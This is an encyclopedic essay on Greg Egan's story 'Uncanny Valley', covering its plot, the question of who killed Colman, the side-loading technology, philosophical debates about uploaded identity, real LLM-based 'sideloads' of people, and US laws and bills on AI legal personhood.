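# Greg Egan's "Uncanny Valley" and the standing of an AI copy of a dead man

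## The story and what happens in it

"Uncanny Valley" is a science fiction novelette (longer than a short story, shorter than a novella) by the Australian writer Greg Egan, published on the website Tor.com on 9 August 2017. Before it appeared, the editor Jonathan Strahan described it in *Greg Egan's Uncanny Valley* as one of his favourites among the pieces he had acquired for the site. The main character, Adam, is a machine with a lifelike artificial body and a partial copy of the mind of Adam Morris, a celebrated television writer who has just died and left the copy his money. Egan calls such a copy a "side-load". Egan narrates in the third person, staying close to what Adam sees and thinks, and almost always calls Morris "the old man". Most of the story takes place in Los Angeles around the middle of this century.

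### The title

The phrase "uncanny valley" comes from robotics. Masahiro Mori, a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, coined it in a 1970 essay, and an authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley*, appeared in 2012. Egan's story borrows the name and the idea. Mori proposed that people warm to a robot as it comes to look more human, until it looks almost fully human and the warmth gives way to revulsion. On a graph of affinity against likeness, this drop forms a valley. His example was an artificial hand that passes for real until somebody shakes it and feels the cold, limp grip. He also put the corpse at the bottom of the valley, and joked that the dead at least don't end up in the part where the living dead move about.

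Adam's appearance shocks nobody. His skin wrinkles properly at the elbow, and strangers take him for a man. The people who recoil from him knew Morris or stood to inherit from him, and they are bothered by how far Adam resembles him. Egan has in effect changed the horizontal axis of Mori's uncanny valley graph from likeness to humans in general to likeness to one particular person.

"The Valley" is also the local name for the San Fernando Valley, the suburban district of Los Angeles north of the Hollywood Hills. Early on, Adam works out that he cannot lawfully leave the country unless he lets someone switch off his body and send it as freight, and he concludes that he is stuck in the Valley for now. The word returns in the last paragraph, where he almost certainly means more by it than the district. Adam has given up his house by then, and he thinks that in twenty years, or a hundred, enough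 others will have joined him in the Valley for him to have something to tell them.

### The plot

The story opens with a long dream of childhood bedrooms and an old typewriter, which the reader later learns is the process of copying Morris's memories. Then Adam, awake and living in Morris's house, decides to go to the funeral. Morris had advised him against it from his hospital bed, because the relatives would be more likely to come after Adam if he attended.

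At the service, Morris's nephew Ryan says he last saw his uncle almost ten years earlier, at the funeral of Morris's husband, Carlos. Adam feels that loss as his own. Cynthia Navarro, who worked with Morris in his best years, describes a night they spent rewriting a season's plot after the lead actress broke her leg. An elderly man sitting next to Adam asks whether Adam remembers him. Adam does not, and the man sends his contact details to Adam's phone. Outside, Ryan's son Gerald calls Adam "Mr. Sixty Percent", because he supposes the copy contains that much of Morris, and promises that Adam will soon be out with the trash. Adam replies that by some metrics it is at least seventy. His lawyers then tell him that the family will contest the will.

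Adam needs money and something to do, and writing is the only trade he has inherited. He spends three weeks watching all of Morris's shows to avoid accidentally repeating one. Most of the material feels as familiar as if he had edited it himself, but occasionally he finds an entire side plot he has never seen before. His three attempts at new scripts fail. When he receives a legal bill for sixty thousand dollars for one week's work, he suspects the lawyers of cheating him. An independent auditor, Lillian Adjani, suggests that he search Morris's laptop for deleted files. The recovered bills show only that the lawyers had charged Morris the same hourly rate, but among them is an invoice from Loadstone, the company that made Adam. It includes an entry for "targeted occlusions", which are memories or traits that Morris had paid the company to leave out.

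Adam first guesses that Morris withheld his talent from him. He tries on the dead man's clothes one by one, counting those he recognises, and considers how to arrange his own destruction. An imagined conversation with Carlos, who insists that Adam still has friends, finally prompts him to call the stranger from the funeral.

The stranger is Patrick Auster, a screenwriter, and over pie in a diner he tells Adam about a decade missing from Adam's memory. Around 2010 Auster approached Morris, then a poor and little-read novelist in New York, about adapting his second novel, *Sadlands*, in which an epidemic of suicides spreads at random across the country. Auster worked on the adaptation, on and off, for six years. At the time, Morris and Carlos were working several badly paid jobs to pay the medical bills of Carlos's sister Adelina, who had raised him and was dying of cancer. A pilot would have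 brought Morris about twenty thousand dollars, and a full series double that. Then a British writer, Nathan Colman, sold Netflix a story with the same premise. The company holding the option on *Sadlands* dropped the project, and neither Auster nor Morris could afford to sue. Later, while the second season of Colman's show was still shooting, a burglar broke into Colman's house and killed him with a BAFTA statuette. Auster tells Adam about the killing as a joke about karma. Adam remembers the novel only in about as much detail as a reviewer's summary, and he doesn't remember Adelina's illness at all. He begins to wonder whether Morris was the burglar.

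Adam next seeks information from Adelina's daughter Beatriz, in San Salvador. Sandra, the Loadstone technician who looks after him, packs him in three padded boxes for the flight and reassembles him at the hotel. Beatriz embraces him and speaks of what he did for her mother. Her grown children join them for lunch, and her son brings a boyfriend. Adam finds it the most normal meal he has had since he acquired a body, and almost persuades himself that he could live on this family's affection. But he has noticed a photograph of Carlos at Beatriz's wedding, and back at the hotel he looks up the date.

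Adam then asks Sandra what exactly Morris had ordered Loadstone to withhold. She tells him that nobody alive can find out, but offers him a trial copy of software that may piece together traces of the blocked memories. Adam takes his time deciding whether to use it. He has already decided to tell neither the police nor Colman's relatives anything, so the knowledge would benefit only him, by giving him either relief that Morris was merely vain or grounds for disowning him. He pays Sandra in cash, opens a panel in his neck, plugs in the memory stick and lies down in the dark. The scenes that come to him run roughly backwards, from Morris weeping after Carlos's death, through Carlos's funeral and last illness, to the years of success in Hollywood and finally the apartment in New York. Afterwards he believes that Carlos killed Colman and that Morris knew.

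Lying on Morris's bed afterwards, Adam cannot decide whether he is a sympathetic outsider judging the dead man or the dead man himself, going over a defence he rehearsed long ago. He thinks he may at last have what he needs to write as well as Morris did, or better, but he would have to carry the same guilt for good, which Morris had tried to spare him. Adam decides against it. He gives Morris's belongings to a thrift store, strikes a deal that leaves the house to the family and most of the money to a hospital in San Salvador, and walks out of the gate with one suitcase.

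### Who killed Nathan Colman

Egan never shows the killing, and no character confesses to it. The reader has to work out what happened from the same scraps of evidence Adam has, and Adam's first conclusion is wrong.

Morris seems to have had a motive. Auster says Morris's grievance against Colman was like a parasitic worm in his brain, because Colman had stolen his novel and, as Morris saw it, taken away the money that might have saved Adelina. The gap in Adam's memory covers exactly those years. But Adam establishes that Morris was living in New York when Colman died in Los Angeles, and as far as Adam can recall, Morris did not go to California until the following year. Auster evidently never suspected Morris. Adam says the simplest explanation for the gap is an innocent one, that Morris might have cut out the whole decade to spare his successor a stale and useless rage.

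The wedding photograph leads Adam to think that Morris had an opportunity to kill Colman. Salvadoran government records date Beatriz's marriage to 4 March 2018, and Colman died on 10 March. Adam reasons that Carlos would not have flown in just for the day, because his family would have expected him to stay for at least a couple of weeks. Morris would have been alone in New York and could have crossed the country by bus, paying cash, without anyone noticing he was gone. Adam concedes that he would find this case laughable if he were a juror.

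Adam's reasoning has another weakness, which he does not mention. The photograph places Carlos in El Salvador six days before the murder, but nothing places him there on the day. During Carlos's trip, with Morris in New York, neither man could see what the other was doing, and Carlos had lost the woman who raised him. Adam is so focused on Morris, whose mind he carries, that he treats Carlos's absence as an alibi.

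The recovered fragments reverse what the evidence suggests. In one, Adam drifts over Los Angeles in memory, waiting for a flicker of recognition that would prove Morris had been there before the move, but he recalls only scenes from films. This is weak evidence that Morris had not been there, since he could have had any such memory blocked. The next fragment is much stronger evidence. Morris sits in the hot New York apartment writing a scene in which a woman takes a man's bloodied fist in her hands, sickened by what he has done, and understands that she pushed him into it without meaning to. When a power cut blanks the screen, he continues by hand, then crumples the page. In the same fragment, Carlos sells their air conditioner and, once the buyer has driven off, asks whether Morris is going to be all right. Morris answers that they don't need that heap of junk. After a silence Carlos says,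 "I just wanted to give you some peace." On the surface the two men are still talking about the air conditioner, but it is hard to read Carlos's line that way after the page about the bloodied fist.

Egan comes nearest to a plain statement when Adam next reflects that turning Carlos in, and offering him up to death row, would have been unthinkable, although the law would have found Morris blameless for doing it. This makes Adam's conclusion and the reason for Morris's silence explicit, but the rest is inference. Readers can naturally infer from the clues that Carlos struck the blow, that he did it to end Morris's torment, and that he went to Los Angeles from El Salvador, but no witness or document in the story confirms any of this, and Egan does not describe the journey. Adam's best evidence is a page of fiction that he, a damaged copy of its author, remembers only in pieces. Even the claim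 that *Sadlands* was stolen rests on Auster's word and a matching premise.

Several earlier passages change their meaning on a second reading. In one of the first dreams, Adam follows the history of the marriage to a moment of sharp doubt, which some unnamed event turns into unshakeable trust. Past that point he finds only darkness, and feels as if he were stumbling through the castle of Bluebeard, the husband in the folk tale who keeps his murdered wives in a locked room. Years later, Morris gives Carlos a small part in one of his shows, as a detective making an arrest, and feels uneasily that they are tempting fate. The side plots that Adam could not recognise probably also take on a new meaning. If Morris based them on the killing and its aftermath, blocking the memories of those events would also have removed the side plots from Adam's memory, though Egan leaves readers to make that connection.

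### Reception

*BSFA 2017 Awards* (2018) lists "Uncanny Valley" among the five works shortlisted for the British Science Fiction Association's Best Shorter Fiction award. Anne Charnock's *The Enclave* won, according to Locus's *2017 BSFA Winners* (2018). Makoto Yamagishi's Japanese translation of Egan's story later won the Japan Science Fiction Convention's Seiun Award for best translated short story, according to File 770's *2020 Seiun Awards* (2020). Three year's-best anthologies for 2018, edited by Neil Clarke, Gardner Dozois and Steve Berman, reprinted the original, according to *Uncanny Valley*, an entry in the online book database Worlds Without End. Egan included the story in his 2020 collection *Instantiation*.

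Sara Uckelman read the story in Berman's volume, a selection of gay speculative fiction. In her review, *"Uncanny Valley" by Greg Egan* (2019), she reports that Adam fell into Mori's valley for her only when Egan made it clear that a robot could feel sexual desire, though she already knew that Adam was a robot. She suspects that the drop will come at a different point for other readers, because the gap between what one perceives and what is there differs from person to person.

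Other reviewers liked the story less. The blogger sohkamyung gave it three stars out of five in *"Uncanny Valley" by Greg Egan* (2017). Call to Reason's *Instantiation*, a review of the 2020 collection, describes a noir-like investigation that covers the same ground as earlier stories of repressed memory, and the reviewer admits to being "not completely sure what happens". The confusion is understandable because Egan uses the name Adam for both the living Morris and the copy in the dreams and recovered memories, so a reader can easily lose track of which one is at the keyboard when the crime comes to light. Scholars seem to have written little or nothing about the story, and the published commentary comes almost entirely from reviewers and fans.

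## How the copy is made and what was left out

Egan explains side-loading in pieces. Adam learns some of it from the Loadstone bills on Morris's laptop and some from Sandra, and the dream passages show what the process felt like.

### From template to body

Loadstone charged Morris first for the template, a ready-made generic mind, and then for each side-loading session. The bills itemize every session, and one item, a "squid operator", baffles Adam. The word almost certainly refers to a superconducting quantum interference device (SQUID), an extremely sensitive magnetic sensor. Active nerve cells carry tiny currents, which produce magnetic fields outside the head hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. A helmet of SQUIDs chilled with liquid helium can record these fields millisecond by millisecond, without surgery. The recordings show when and roughly where large groups of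 cells fire together, but not how individual cells connect, and many different patterns of current inside the head could produce the same field outside it.

This limit would explain why Loadstone needs a template. Uploading a brain to run as software requires a scan far more detailed than SQUIDs can provide. A company that already has a working generic mind needs only enough data to correct it. Its technicians could show Morris a picture or ask him a question, compare his brain's response with the template's, and adjust the template until the two matched. Egan does not describe the procedure, but this reconstruction is consistent with the bills.

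Adam experiences the sessions as one long dream on Loadstone's servers. He wants to wake up, but when he tries to imagine the room he will wake in, he pictures rooms from decades earlier. He follows associations from one memory to the next, sensing that whatever he fails to grasp now will be gone for good. He also samples the memories, so that a few of Morris's nights with Carlos stand in for all the others.

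The template presumably fills in whatever the sessions miss. Carlos once told Morris he was too good a person to notice when people were cheating him, but Adam suspects his lawyers as soon as he sees a large bill. Adam wonders whether cynicism is a default setting in the template. If it is, the part of him that did not come from Morris is a stock personality, and he cannot easily tell which of his reactions come from it.

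Morris was alive to inspect the copy. He and Adam spoke at least a dozen times in the last month of Morris's life, and Morris could have ordered Loadstone to shut Adam down, though Adam learned this only later. Adam's senses are good enough to smell bacon three booths away in a diner. If he says a code phrase four times, he loses consciousness and Sandra can take him apart. Loadstone backs up his mind every day, so if his body were destroyed he would lose at most a day's memories. But somebody would have to order the restoration, and when he thinks about destroying himself, he doubts that any of the companies behind him would be obliged to give the order.

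### The method in "Zendegi"

Egan had already used side-loading in his 2010 novel *Zendegi*, set mostly in a near-future Iran. Nasim Golestani, a computer scientist, runs a virtual reality platform in Tehran and wants to make its computer-controlled characters, called "proxies", more lifelike. She starts from a public map of the human brain, compiled from scans of thousands of organ donors, and refines it with scans of a living person. Her first success is a proxy with the skills of Iran's football captain. She side-loads skills because this takes less computing power than uploading them, according to the review by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Association of New Zealand. She does not copy the captain's personality because, according to the review in the online magazine Strange Horizons, his contract forbids it and the technology could not do it.

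Martin Seymour, an Australian journalist living in Tehran, has terminal cancer, and his wife has died in a car accident. He then asks Nasim for something much harder, a proxy of himself to guide his young son, Javeed. *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan* describes this as an increasingly desperate search for a substitute father, while the Strange Horizons reviewer wonders whether Martin is also trying to soften his own fear of death. Nasim scans his brain while she prompts him with images and memories. To test the result, Martin enters the virtual world disguised as Javeed. The proxy takes him for the boy and overreacts to his behaviour so badly that Martin is distressed. After his death, Nasim decides the project was a mistake. She still thinks copying a whole person would be a noble aim, but now believes it is wrong to force a mutilated part of one into software.

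Adam is a far better copy than Martin's proxy, but he is still the kind of partial person that Nasim concluded nobody should make. Martin wanted his proxy to do a job for somebody else, whereas Morris left Adam a fortune and no duties. Nasim's proxy was incomplete because she could do no better, but Morris paid to have some things left out of Adam.

### Targeted occlusions and Stitcher

Someone who wants to hide a crime with a targeted occlusion has to tell the technicians what to block. Adam expects that privacy law protects the memories as they flow into the copy, but he doubts that it protects a customer's instructions. Morris could hardly have asked Loadstone to leave out a murder, so he would have had to name innocent events that surrounded it. Adam compares this to a cancer surgeon cutting out healthy tissue around a tumour.

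The wide margin has a second use, which Egan leaves readers to work out. Because memories lead to one another, remembering Adelina's illness would have led Adam to the debts, then to the money that *Sadlands* might have brought in, and then to the man who took the idea. To prevent this, Morris had to leave out the whole period, including much that reflected well on him, such as the pay cheques he handed over for a woman who did not know who he was.

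The cut still leaves traces. Adam remembers Morris and Carlos haggling over a second-hand air conditioner in New York, but not the day they sold one. He also has Morris's complete trust in Carlos, but no memory of the event that produced it. For a long time none of this reveals what Morris did, because side-loading misses so much by accident that one more gap is easy to overlook. Morris's carelessness with a bill is the only reason Adam learns that some of the gaps are deliberate.

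The details of the order cannot be recovered. Sandra mentions homomorphic encryption, a real technique for computing on data while it stays encrypted, which would let Loadstone's software carry out a customer's wishes without any employee being able to read them. But she admits that such software is rarely perfect and sometimes misses things it should collect, and Adam concludes that it must also let through some of what it should block. Thousands of fragments of the forbidden memories may have slipped through, each too small for Adam to notice. Stitcher, an unreleased program she gives him, looks for associations among these fragments and turns some of them into threads he can follow. She warns him that it will recognise only an unpredictable fraction, and that he may learn nothing more interesting than the colour of his mother's sweater on his first day of school.

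Adam trusts Stitcher's output more than he should. The program joins fragments into scenes, so it has to select which fragments belong together, and Adam has nothing to check the scenes against. Earlier in the story, when he imagines Carlos talking to him, he admits that he may be inventing the conversation. After he plugs in the memory stick, he still has no better way to tell memory from invention.

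### The loss of Morris's talent

Adam's first theory, that Morris kept his talent from him out of vanity, is close to the truth about the effect but wrong about the motive. Morris wanted to spare Adam the guilt over Colman's death. But Morris had been writing from that guilt for decades, and in the recovered scene in New York he is already trying to turn the killing into a script. When he removed the guilt, he also removed what he wrote about. When he told Adam in the hospital that he hoped the copy would outdo him, he seems not to have realised that he had made this nearly impossible.

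Egan leaves some doubt about this explanation. Morris had published novels and sold a story to the *New Yorker* before Colman died, so he could write without that particular guilt, although few people read him. Adam has made only three attempts at writing, and only he has judged them. He also lacks much of Morris for purely technical reasons. Still, Adam accepts the explanation when he turns down the chance to write from the recovered guilt.

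### Whether Adam is Morris

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes whether uploads would be conscious from whether they would be the same people as their originals. He cautiously answers yes to the first question. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same work, so the person's behaviour never changes. It would be strange if consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced, and almost as strange if it faded while the person sincerely insisted that everything felt normal. So it probably survives the whole process. But this argument requires a perfect functional duplicate, which Adam is not. He might still be conscious, but the argument doesn't show that he is.

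On the second question, the optimistic view is that the upload is the original person, who has therefore survived. The pessimistic view is that the upload is at best somebody new, so a person whose brain is destroyed in the process has died. Chalmers gives an argument for each. The pessimist's argument begins with a scan that leaves the original unharmed, so that a biological "BioDave" and a digital "DigiDave" exist side by side. Dave seems to be BioDave, who keeps his possessions and friends, while DigiDave seems to be a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

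The optimist imagines replacing one per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. No single step seems enough to end one person and begin another, so the fully artificial Dave should still be Dave. If so, it is hard to see why doing the same thing in an instant should kill him. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before an instant upload. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

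Adam's history supports the pessimist's view. He and the dying Morris talked across a hospital bed, and neither could have mistaken himself for the other. An optimist has two main replies. The first is the closest-continuer theory, which holds that a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to him. Adam would then have become Morris when Morris died, even though nothing in Adam changed at that moment. The second, which Chalmers considers the optimist's best reply, treats the case as fission. It draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that a person who splits in two is not identical to either half but has the relation that matters in survival to both. Morris could then have survived in Adam, at least in part, without Adam being the same person as him.

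The argument from gradual replacement helps Adam even less. Nobody replaced any of Morris's brain. The template changed step by step, as each session made it more like Morris. If small steps preserve identity, then Adam is still the template, a generic mind that has acquired another man's memories. That sounds absurd, partly because it is unclear whether the template was ever anybody, but a defender of the gradual argument would have to explain why it doesn't follow.

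Adam has no settled view either. When he tries on Morris's clothes and counts the ones he recognises, he treats identity as a score, and fears that his may be as low as thirty per cent. This is a poor test, because other people could recognise the clothes too. His love for Carlos is much stronger evidence of continuity, because it governs what he does. He has no wish to find another partner, and he grieves for a man he never met. Yet he can also tell himself that Carlos is just a character in someone else's story, a thought Morris is unlikely to have had.

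Adam lies on Morris's bed, unsure whether he is judging the dead man or is the dead man making excuses, and asks how close he has come to crossing the line between the two. A theory on which survival comes in degrees fits this scene best. Chalmers finds such theories counterintuitive when every part of a brain has a perfect replacement, but the objection has less force for a copy with so much missing. Such a theory also leaves Adam some choice, since he could take on more of Morris, through Stitcher and the guilt, and he decides not to.

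### Real sideloads

Alexey Turchin, a Russian advocate of life extension, took the word "sideloading" from *Zendegi* and applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) defines the term as building a model of a living person and improving it with that person's feedback. In its summary of the novel, Martin adjusts his proxy until nobody could tell it from him, but the outcome Egan wrote is less happy.

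Turchin's method uses only text. He wrote a list of facts about himself, starting with those that best predict his behaviour, and added fifteen years of diaries and samples of his chat messages. The language model follows about thirty rules for using this material to play him. He then asked it questions, corrected its mistakes by adding facts or rules, and asked again. The general-purpose language model plays the same role as the template in Egan's story, and it causes the trouble Adam suspects in his own case. Turchin and Sitelew report that the copy came out cruder and more aggressive than Turchin, probably because the model fell back on stereotypes about men of his age and nationality.

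They propose three main measures of quality. "Facts" is the share of questions about the person's life that the model answers correctly, and Turchin's model scored 70 per cent. "Vibe" is how well it captures his style and personality, and it scored 20 per cent. "Brilliant insights" are new ideas worthy of the original, and here it scored near zero. Turchin tested for these by asking for an interesting tweet, and usually got something banal. A fourth measure, "coarseness", compares the roughly 1,000 pages of memories he had recorded with the 10,000 he thinks he could write, which gives 10 per cent. These are all Turchin's own estimates, made with the models of 2024, and he showed samples to only two friends. Even so, the order of the scores seems to fit Adam, who has most of Morris's facts but can't write anything worth filming.

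Turchin and Sitelew also cite a test in which Schwitzgebel and colleagues gave GPT-3, an earlier language model, extra training to answer questions as the philosopher Daniel Dennett would. Experts could pick out Dennett's real answers more often than chance, but ordinary readers could not.

Morris's dilemma over what to withhold also arises in real sideloading. Turchin and Sitelew observe that a good sideload should include details of its original's sex life, tax evasion and passwords, but that including them makes a leak dangerous and omitting them makes the sideload less faithful. Turchin advises including them under a notice saying that the whole file is fiction, and adding something obviously invented, such as a pink elephant in the sky, so that the author can deny any of it.

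In 2026 Turchin made a model of a dead friend, Igor Kiriluk, a Russian researcher and transhumanist who died of cardiac arrest in September 2022, aged 47. The source material is about 4,000 pages long and includes private messages, scientific publications and memories supplied by his mother, who holds the rights to his data and gave her consent. Kiriluk never consented, although Turchin believes he would have. He also could not correct the model, so by Turchin's own definition it is hardly a sideload. It is closer to what Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, which rebuilds a person from records, though Chalmers had in mind a superintelligence working towards a near-perfect duplicate.

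In its first 22 days, in February 2026, the model held more than 740 conversation sessions with Kiriluk's mother, his friends and strangers. One close friend said it captured his style, slang and interests very accurately, while other people reacted badly, mostly because of their religious or philosophical beliefs. The model often forgets things, keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished doctorate, and has to be corrected by hand every day.

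It also talks about its feelings, mentioning itching legs and swings in blood sugar and describing the unfinished dissertation as a phantom pain. There is good reason not to take these remarks at face value, because a separate program picks the bodily complaints at random. After choosing diabetes, that program cannot choose it again for 25 messages.

One critic of the project objected more generally that a language model's reports of feeling are no evidence that it feels anything. The critic argued that when Balzac wrote about a character weeping over a dead lover, he did not have to feel that grief in full, because a writer learns an easier way to produce the words, and a language model probably learns an even easier one. Turchin largely agreed. He thinks the feeling comes from the human in the conversation, who lends it to the model through empathy.

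The same objection would apply to Adam if he were real. If Loadstone shaped the template by matching its responses to Morris's, Adam would talk and behave like a grieving man whether or not he felt any grief. Gerald, outside the funeral, has no way to find out whether he does. Readers know more only because Egan shows them Adam's thoughts.

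## What the law lets the copy do

Gerald cannot know what Adam feels, but he has better grounds for what he says about Adam's legal status. When Adam points out that the funeral was open to the public, Gerald tells him that he isn't part of the public. Corbin, one of Adam's lawyers, soon tells Adam that US law does not recognise him as a person, so he cannot sue anyone, and nobody can sue or prosecute him.

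### Adam's legal position

In practice Adam can do more than this suggests. He can spend from three accounts without trouble, though he reflects that stock-trading programs probably can too. He can call a driverless car, but he pays a surcharge for "unsupervised driving", apparently because a car with only Adam in it counts as empty. Thirty-nine jurisdictions let him walk the streets alone, as they already let pizza-delivery robots do, as long as somebody renews his licence. He has to travel as freight when he flies. Sandra, who filled in the forms for his licence in El Salvador, warns him not to lose it because she won't rescue him from the scrapyard.

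While Adam still suspects that Morris killed Colman, he considers what would happen if the police found out. A court could order Loadstone to erase every copy of Adam's software, and could have the city crush his body alongside unroadworthy cars. This would not legally be a punishment, because punishment requires a trial and the law does not recognize Adam as a person who can be tried.

Egan doesn't say on what grounds a court would do this. English law once let the Crown seize a deodand, an object that had caused a death. Adam's body couldn't have caused the death, since Loadstone built it more than thirty years after the killing. A judge would more likely treat a machine with a murderer's memories as a safety risk, like a car with bad brakes.

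Whether Adam has any legal personhood depends on the theory, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes two. On the orthodox theory, which the American jurist John Chipman Gray set out in 1909, a legal person is anything with at least one legal right or duty. The legal scholar Visa Kurki objects that this doesn't match how courts use the word. Laws against cruelty arguably give animals rights, yet judges do not call animals persons. Kurki therefore treats personhood as a bundle of active and passive parts, no single one of which is necessary or sufficient. The active parts include the power to make contracts and the capacity to be liable for harm. The passive parts include protection from violence, the ability to own property and not being property oneself.

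A baby has most of the passive parts of legal personhood and almost none of the active ones. Adam could handle the active parts as well as any adult, but US law gives him neither kind, and other entities own him.

### Estonian residency

Adam has official standing in one country, Estonia, which classifies him as a person for limited purposes. He has opened accounts there as a digital resident. Gina, his other lawyer, says this makes some things easier but does not put the money out of the courts' reach.

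Estonia has offered a real version of this, called e-residency, since December 2014. It gives foreigners a state-issued digital identity they can use to sign documents and to set up and run an Estonian company online. It does not make them citizens or tax residents, or give them the right to enter or live in Estonia. Banks decide for themselves whether to open an account for an e-resident.

Adam could not get Estonian e-residency today, because applicants need a passport or similar document and he has neither a passport nor a birth certificate. Applicants also undergo a background check and give their fingerprints. The real scheme gives a digital signature to somebody who is already a person, whereas in the story the residency makes Adam a person, within limits. On the orthodox theory, that would be enough to make him a legal person in Estonia. If his residency also let him run an Estonian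 company, as the real one would, that company could have hired him his own lawyer, a possibility Egan does not take up.

### The companies that own him

Adam, like a laptop, cannot legally inherit money, so Morris's lawyers created a trust and a set of companies. The companies have no shareholders and exist only to own Adam. Human figureheads hold the official posts and collect stipends that Adam considers unearned, but he cannot instruct or dismiss them. When he wants to check the lawyers' fees, the auditor, Lillian Adjani, explains that companies without shareholders have to disclose very little. A court could order the companies to open their books, but Adam cannot be the client a lawyer would need to make the request.

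Americans can already leave money for the benefit of something that cannot own it. Davis explains in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that Utah's pet trust law treats a pet like a legal person for one purpose, to ensure that money set aside for its care is spent on its care. Under the model trust law that most states have adopted, a court can appoint somebody to enforce such a trust. A pet whose trustee is dishonest may therefore have better protection than Adam, who can read the bills himself but has no standing to challenge them.

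The ownerless companies resemble a proposal that the law professor Shawn Bayern made in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), three years before Egan's story. Bayern observed that Bitcoin already let software do business for itself, without a bank or financial ties to any existing person. He suggested combining this with a limited liability company (LLC) that has no members, the legal term for an LLC's owners.

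To create a company controlled by software, a human founder sets up an ordinary LLC as its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, which says that the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides and will continue without members. Then the founder resigns. The company, now controlled by the software, is still a legal person, so it can own land, sign contracts and go to court. Bayern's *In the Company of Robots* (2021) notes that the software does not even have to be intelligent.

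The resignation is the obvious weak point. Under the model LLC law that many states follow, a company dissolves after ninety days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. Critics have replied that courts would find some way to block the arrangement. Bayern (2019) lists their reasons in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*: his reading departs too far from legal experience, judges will fear a robot takeover, or the law is there to promote human rights. In a shorter piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks how an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so never act. He adds that one permissive state would probably be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of its home state.

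The comparison is a good answer to the view that a company must have a human in effective control, since the law already tolerates companies that nobody effectively controls. But it would not bind a judge who read the statute as requiring at least one member.

Other scholars have examined what would follow if Bayern is right. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, considers the idea under Swiss law and describes the result as de facto legal personhood for the software. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted that the technique works and found it alarming. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller helps most.

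Morris's lawyers used only half of Bayern's idea. Their companies have no owners, but people hold the posts that Bayern would have given to the software. If the lawyers had tied the companies to Adam's decisions, he could have dismissed Gina, ordered an audit and signed contracts in a company's name. They may have expected a court to strike down such an arrangement, or preferred a client who could not question them. Adam briefly considers something closer to Bayern's starting point, converting his money into digital currencies he could hold without papers, but decides they are too volatile.

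### State laws against AI personhood

In 2022, after Egan's story appeared, Idaho became the first American state to legislate against AI personhood. Liebman recounts that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) passed the House by 50 to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, and took effect on 1 July that year. It is now part of the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), which bars granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The law preserves the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho recognised before the bill took effect. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal the ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies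 that AI runs.

Utah's law is more thorough. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars every court, legislature and rule-making body in the state from granting or recognising personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. Because the ban covers recognition, a Utah judge could not give effect to the status Adam has in Estonia. His lawyers might argue that a copy of a human mind is not artificial intelligence, a term the chapter leaves undefined. But then he would probably count as an inanimate object, which is another listed category, and he would not qualify as a human being, which the chapter defines as a member of *Homo sapiens*. Companies are not on the list, so the chapter would not prevent Utah from recognising the ones that own him as legal persons.

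The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings court cases on behalf of animals, sued in January 2025 to have Utah's law struck down. Davis, writing for the organisation, argues that the legislature has taken away a question that Utah's constitution leaves to judges. The case was still pending in June 2026.

Other states have gone less far or have not finished. North Dakota's 2023 law began as a similar ban, but the legislature reduced it to a general definition of "person", according to Liebman. In April 2026, Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The law firm Orrick says the law also excludes AI from other terms, including "human being" and "life". Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and the last step listed in LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House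 Bill HB3546* (2026) is a referral on 1 April.

Liebman found that the backers of the Idaho and Utah laws shared a conservative political and religious outlook. Support for such laws has since spread more widely. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, is proposing a law to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability.

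Ohio's bill would affect Adam most directly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which includes a side-load. It would declare such systems nonsentient for all legal purposes. Adam could not marry, hold a financial account or own a script. Anything he earned would go to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating him, which might be Loadstone or the shell companies. The bill would also void any appointment of an AI as a manager or director, which would block the version of Bayern's plan in which software formally holds such a post. Missouri's Senate Bill 859, which a committee heard in March 2026, has similar bans on AI directors and AI-owned property, according to Didonna's *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (2026).

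The Ohio sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants courts to hold that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). His bill makes the owner or user responsible for harm, and lets victims pursue the people behind a shell company if those people deliberately gave it too little money to pay for damage. The bill would work poorly against Morris's arrangement. If Adam injured somebody, the companies would have little more than the cost of his upkeep, they have no shareholders to pursue, and Morris is dead. Only Loadstone would have money, and to get any of it the victim would generally have to prove that Adam was defective.

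Ohio House Bill 469 is not law. A House committee has held three hearings on it, where the industry group TechNet opposed it and the Alliance for Secure AI supported it, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*. The House's *House Bill 469* lists no vote.

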